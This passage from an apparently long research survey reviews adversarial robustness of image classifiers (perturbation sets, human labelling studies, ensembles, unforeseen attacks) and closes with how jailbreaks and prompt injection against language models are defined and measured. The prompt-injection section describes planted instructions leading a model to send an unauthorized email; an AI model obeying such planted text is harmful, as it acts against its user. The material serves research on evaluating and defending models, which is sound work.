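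The measurement is strong evidence that overlap isn't the main cause of the trade-off on these datasets. None of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 2r of a training image from another class, so with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of new images do. A denser sample might contain closer pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

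But even if a good classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of each class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbor rule, and a new photograph of a dog may be closer to a cat in the training set than to any dog. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues also has a classifier that is almost perfectly accurate and robust, but a learner with too few examples can't find it.

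Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining trade-off to training methods. Of the methods they tested, adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and raised both standard and robust test accuracy. Unlabeled and generated images later raised both accuracies too by improving generalization, which fits this explanation.

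### Voting over robust networks

The 2026 theorems suggest another remedy: training many robust classifiers on random subsamples and combining their predictions by vote. Montasser presents voting as a response to the overfitting that Schmidt and colleagues observed, but the theorems' procedure has not been tested at scale on adversarially trained networks.

The closest recent experiments test something different. *CEAR* (2026) measures the certified accuracy of five image networks that vote together, but it trains them with random noise instead of adversarial training, and it varies the labels across networks instead of giving each one a random subsample. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) studies systems that detect intrusions in computer networks. When it combined models trained without adversarial training, attacks made for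 other models succeeded against 60% of targets under a simple majority vote, 55% when the models' scores were averaged, and 52% when a further classifier combined their outputs. The paper concludes that combining models does not reliably improve robustness by itself. It also tests a combination of adversarially trained models, but attacks borrowed from other models are weaker than the worst-case adversary in the definition of robust loss.

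CIFAR-10 without added images would be a good setting for a proper test because the theorems' assumptions come closest to holding there. Zhai and colleagues trained a network on all 50,000 labeled images, and it resisted a seven-step search on 96.7% of them, close to the perfect robust training accuracy that the realizable theorem requires. Networks trained with millions of generated images don't fit their training sets this well.

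Such a vote would start at a disadvantage because each network would train on only part of the data, and robust accuracy drops when data are scarce. In the same experiment, it fell from 50.0% with 50,000 labeled images to 37.5% with 10,000. The vote could make up for this only if the networks err at different points within each perturbation set, but many of their errors may coincide, since attacks made for one network often fool another. A fair test would also have to attack the vote as a whole. A perturbation that fools one network may not change the majority, but a search against all the networks together may find one that fools most of them.

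## Human judgments and real attacks as tests of the perturbation set

The theorems and experiments so far take the perturbation set U(x) as given. Low robust loss over U(x) means that a network is robust in the ordinary sense only if people would give every member of the set the label y and the set contains the alterations the network will encounter. A norm ball can fail both conditions, because it may include images that people would label differently and it leaves out harmless changes such as a small rotation.

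### Distance and perceived similarity

Norms are convenient but match perception poorly. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two MNIST images, a 7 and a 9, that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Changing every pixel value of a digit by 0.25 leaves it easy to read but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 7. An ℓ2 ball around the image of the 7 large enough to include this harmless change therefore also includes the 9.

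Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. Rotations and shifts show that it isn't necessary. In two CIFAR-10 examples, a slight rotation or shift moved the image an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.8, more than 30 times the leaderboard's radius of 0.5.

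To test sufficiency, they ran three online studies with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The last three columns give the participants' average accuracy:

| Images | Size of change | Participants | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
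|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 from MNIST | about 5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 100 from CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 distance 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| 100 from CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ distance 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Guessing would give 10%, so an accuracy of 3% means that participants saw a different digit. However, the CIFAR-10 distances are much larger than those on the leaderboard. The ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times the leaderboard's 8/255, and the ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's 0.5. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes may not fool people.

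### Label changes inside the ball

If people would label some z in U(x) differently from x, truth proximity fails, so a classifier can have low robust risk but high error-region risk.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that perturbations within an ℓ∞ ball can change the label people give an MNIST digit. They altered test images, some by program and some by hand, and mixed them with unaltered ones. Forty people each labeled 100 images. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the labelers agreed on a new one. At radius r = 0.3, the label changed for 21% of the images altered by program and 26% of those altered by hand. At r = 0.4, the shares were 37% and 88%.

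One network in the study was certified to give the correct test label throughout the ball of radius 0.4 for 87% of test images, so its robust risk on the test set is provably at most 13%. But it agreed with people on only 12% of the 50 images altered by hand at that radius, which puts its error-region risk, judged by these images, at about 88%.

On images where people had changed the label at r = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while an adversarially trained network never did. These figures come from few images, but the direction of the difference follows from the definitions, because a network that answers y throughout U(x) must be wrong wherever in that set people see a different class.

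Yang and colleagues measured large distances between MNIST images of different classes, but a network could still be robust over too large a region, giving the same label to images that people would label differently. The measured distances are only between images in the dataset. MNIST contains only centered and straightened digits and may lack the intermediate images where people's labels change, so its test set may not reveal the problem.

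Let r*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image that people would label differently. A ball around x with a radius above r*(x) contains at least one such image. Reducing the radius below r*(x) excludes them all, but also excludes more distant images that still show the same thing as x.

A distance that matched perception would avoid this choice, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. If a distance places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one labeled example per class is enough to classify every image perfectly, by giving each image the label of its nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define such a distance, as 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

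Bartoldson and colleagues looked for label changes at the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labeled these altered images. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points less than on the unaltered versions, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28%, were invalid. On 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

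Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The other 1,902 failures remain, so most of the failures the benchmark counts are real. The exact share is uncertain because there were only three human labelers, all from the research team.

If people are right on all the images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy is 90.5%, close to the level at which the fitted scaling law flattens out. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute this limit to invalid images. The definition of robust loss allows higher accuracy, because the balls around the CIFAR-10 images that Yang and colleagues measured don't overlap. But a network that scored far above 90% would probably have to give the original label to images in which people no longer see it.

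### Alterations outside the set

A network may also encounter alterations that its training didn't cover. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen adversary as one whose perturbation set strictly contains the set used in training. Without further assumptions, the robust risk can be arbitrarily higher over the larger set than over the smaller one.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against an ℓ∞ ball of radius 4/255, where it reached a robust accuracy of 71.0%. Robust accuracy fell to 8.7% when the adversary could choose either a perturbation from that ball or a rotation of up to 30 degrees with a shift of up to three pixels. Training against both sets raised it to 65.7%. But it fell to 56.0% when the adversary combined a smaller rotation and shift with smaller pixel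 changes, a combination that is in neither set.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved, using the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, that some pairs of perturbation sets conflict. In the earlier example, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.06 is enough to reverse all 10,000 weak features, although the changes add up to 600. An ℓ1 ball of radius 2 limits the sum of all the changes to 2, which is exactly the change needed to reverse the strong feature.

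A + input with reversed weak features then has the same distribution as a − input with a reversed strong feature, so the more often a classifier labels one correctly, the more often it mislabels the other. Every classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2 when averaged over the two sets, which a constant classifier already achieves.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against eight kinds of alteration. For each kind, they added up a network's accuracy at six sizes of change and expressed it as a percentage of what adversarial training against that same kind achieves. The unforeseen score is the average over six kinds, including warping, simulated fog and simulated snow. For networks trained against ℓ∞ balls, the results were:

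| Training radius | Standard accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some robustness transfers, since every network in the table that trained against a ball has at least twice the unforeseen score of the ordinary network. But when the ℓ∞ training radius grows from 8/255 to 16/255, the ℓ∞ score rises by 6.5 points while the unforeseen score falls by 4.7, so a test with ℓ∞ balls alone would show only the improvement. Training against ℓ2 balls gave a better unforeseen score, 50.7. Training against both kinds of ball took twice the computation and reached 50.9.

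Other alterations, such as the stickers and fake eyeglasses mentioned in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019), are hard to define mathematically. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) proposes learning U(x) from examples. A generative model is trained on pairs of original and altered images to produce an altered image from an original and a short numerical code. U(x) is then the set of images that the model produces from x for all codes within a ball. The method can describe changes in lighting and common image corruptions, and the learned sets can be used for both adversarial training and certificates. But the sets represent only the kinds of change that someone has collected, so they don't include new kinds that an adversary invents.

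### What real attackers do

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of rules for the adversary as a security problem should describe at least one convincing real situation where those rules apply. Small changes make sense when the attacker has to preserve what people see. Kang and colleagues give the example of advertisers who alter an ad's pixels to get past ad blockers but still need the ad to look right to customers. Sharif and colleagues note that airport guards can step in if someone is visibly in disguise. A spammer, by contrast, can write a completely new message.

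Evidence from industry suggests that attackers seldom behave like the adversary in the definition of robust loss, who knows the classifier and finds the worst member of U(x). *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, in a collaboration between industry and academia, could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that attackers on intrusion detectors have no access to the model's gradients and that dependencies between the features of network traffic limit the changes they can make. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organizations knew about adversarial examples but lacked tools to study them, and described the threat as "futuristic".

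Robust risk can therefore overestimate the damage in practice when attackers know little about the classifier, and underestimate it when they can use inputs outside U(x). The absence of known attacks is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers have no reason to use a sophisticated method while a simple one works, and victims may not recognize or report an attack.

### The case for a precise set

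Researchers who work with norm balls can accept much of this criticism. A ball defines exactly which perturbations a network must withstand, so others can check a claim of robustness and compare defenses. Without a fixed set, the failures of the defenses accepted in 2018 would have been much harder to demonstrate. A network that fails within a small ball also fails on every set that contains the ball, so the test can refute a claim of robustness even though it can't establish one. This argument holds only if people would still give the failing image its original label, which was true of 72% of the failures that Bartoldson and colleagues examined.

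*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study robustness that doesn't depend on attackers. A network can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and still do no better than guessing after changes that would hardly affect a person's answers, so robustness measures a kind of progress that standard accuracy doesn't.

Tramèr and colleagues reply that robustness over a badly chosen ball can do harm, since even networks trained at radii below 0.1 on MNIST were more vulnerable than undefended ones to alterations that change an image's correct label. This objection applies mainly to training on the ball. A ball is still useful for testing if it contains some images that people label correctly and the network does not.

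### Why language models lack an agreed set

Researchers have not agreed on which inputs to allow for language models or on what counts as an error. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this makes progress even harder to track than it was for image classifiers.

An image classifier must give different answers to different images, so every input in the perturbation set U(x) has to be close enough to x to have the same label. But a developer may want a language model never to give instructions for building explosives, whatever the input. Researchers therefore almost always let the adversary submit any text. U(x) is then the same set for every x, so the robust risk is 0 if no text produces a harmful answer and 1 if any text does. Rando and colleagues say that most models can still produce harmful answers under attack. Those models all have a robust risk of 1, so the measure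 can't show which is safer. Some studies also let the adversary retrain the model, which no set of inputs can represent.

An error is hard to define for a language model because there is no label y to compare with the output. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but such judges are less reliable than people, and many count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. People without expertise also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work. Some harmful outputs reveal no weakness, for example when a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. Sometimes several harmless answers add up to a harmful one, so no single output is the error. A model that refuses every request never produces a harmful answer, just as a constant classifier never changes its prediction. Researchers must therefore also measure usefulness,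 but no fixed test set covers everything people use these models for.

The error is often easier to identify in prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. If the model then sends an email that its user didn't authorize, the attack has succeeded. But the attacker's text can be almost anything, so the set of allowed inputs remains open-ended.

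Researchers could choose an artificial set, such as every prefix of 20 tokens (the word pieces that models read) added to a request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 such prefixes. The set is finite, and the definition of robust loss would apply to it once researchers fixed a yes-or-no rule for harm. Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific work, and they see little hope for the security of language models in general if researchers can't make progress on those. They also discuss the view that the field is right to skip such toy problems and confront unrestricted attackers directly. They agree that demonstrating an attack on a loosely defined problem is worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate.
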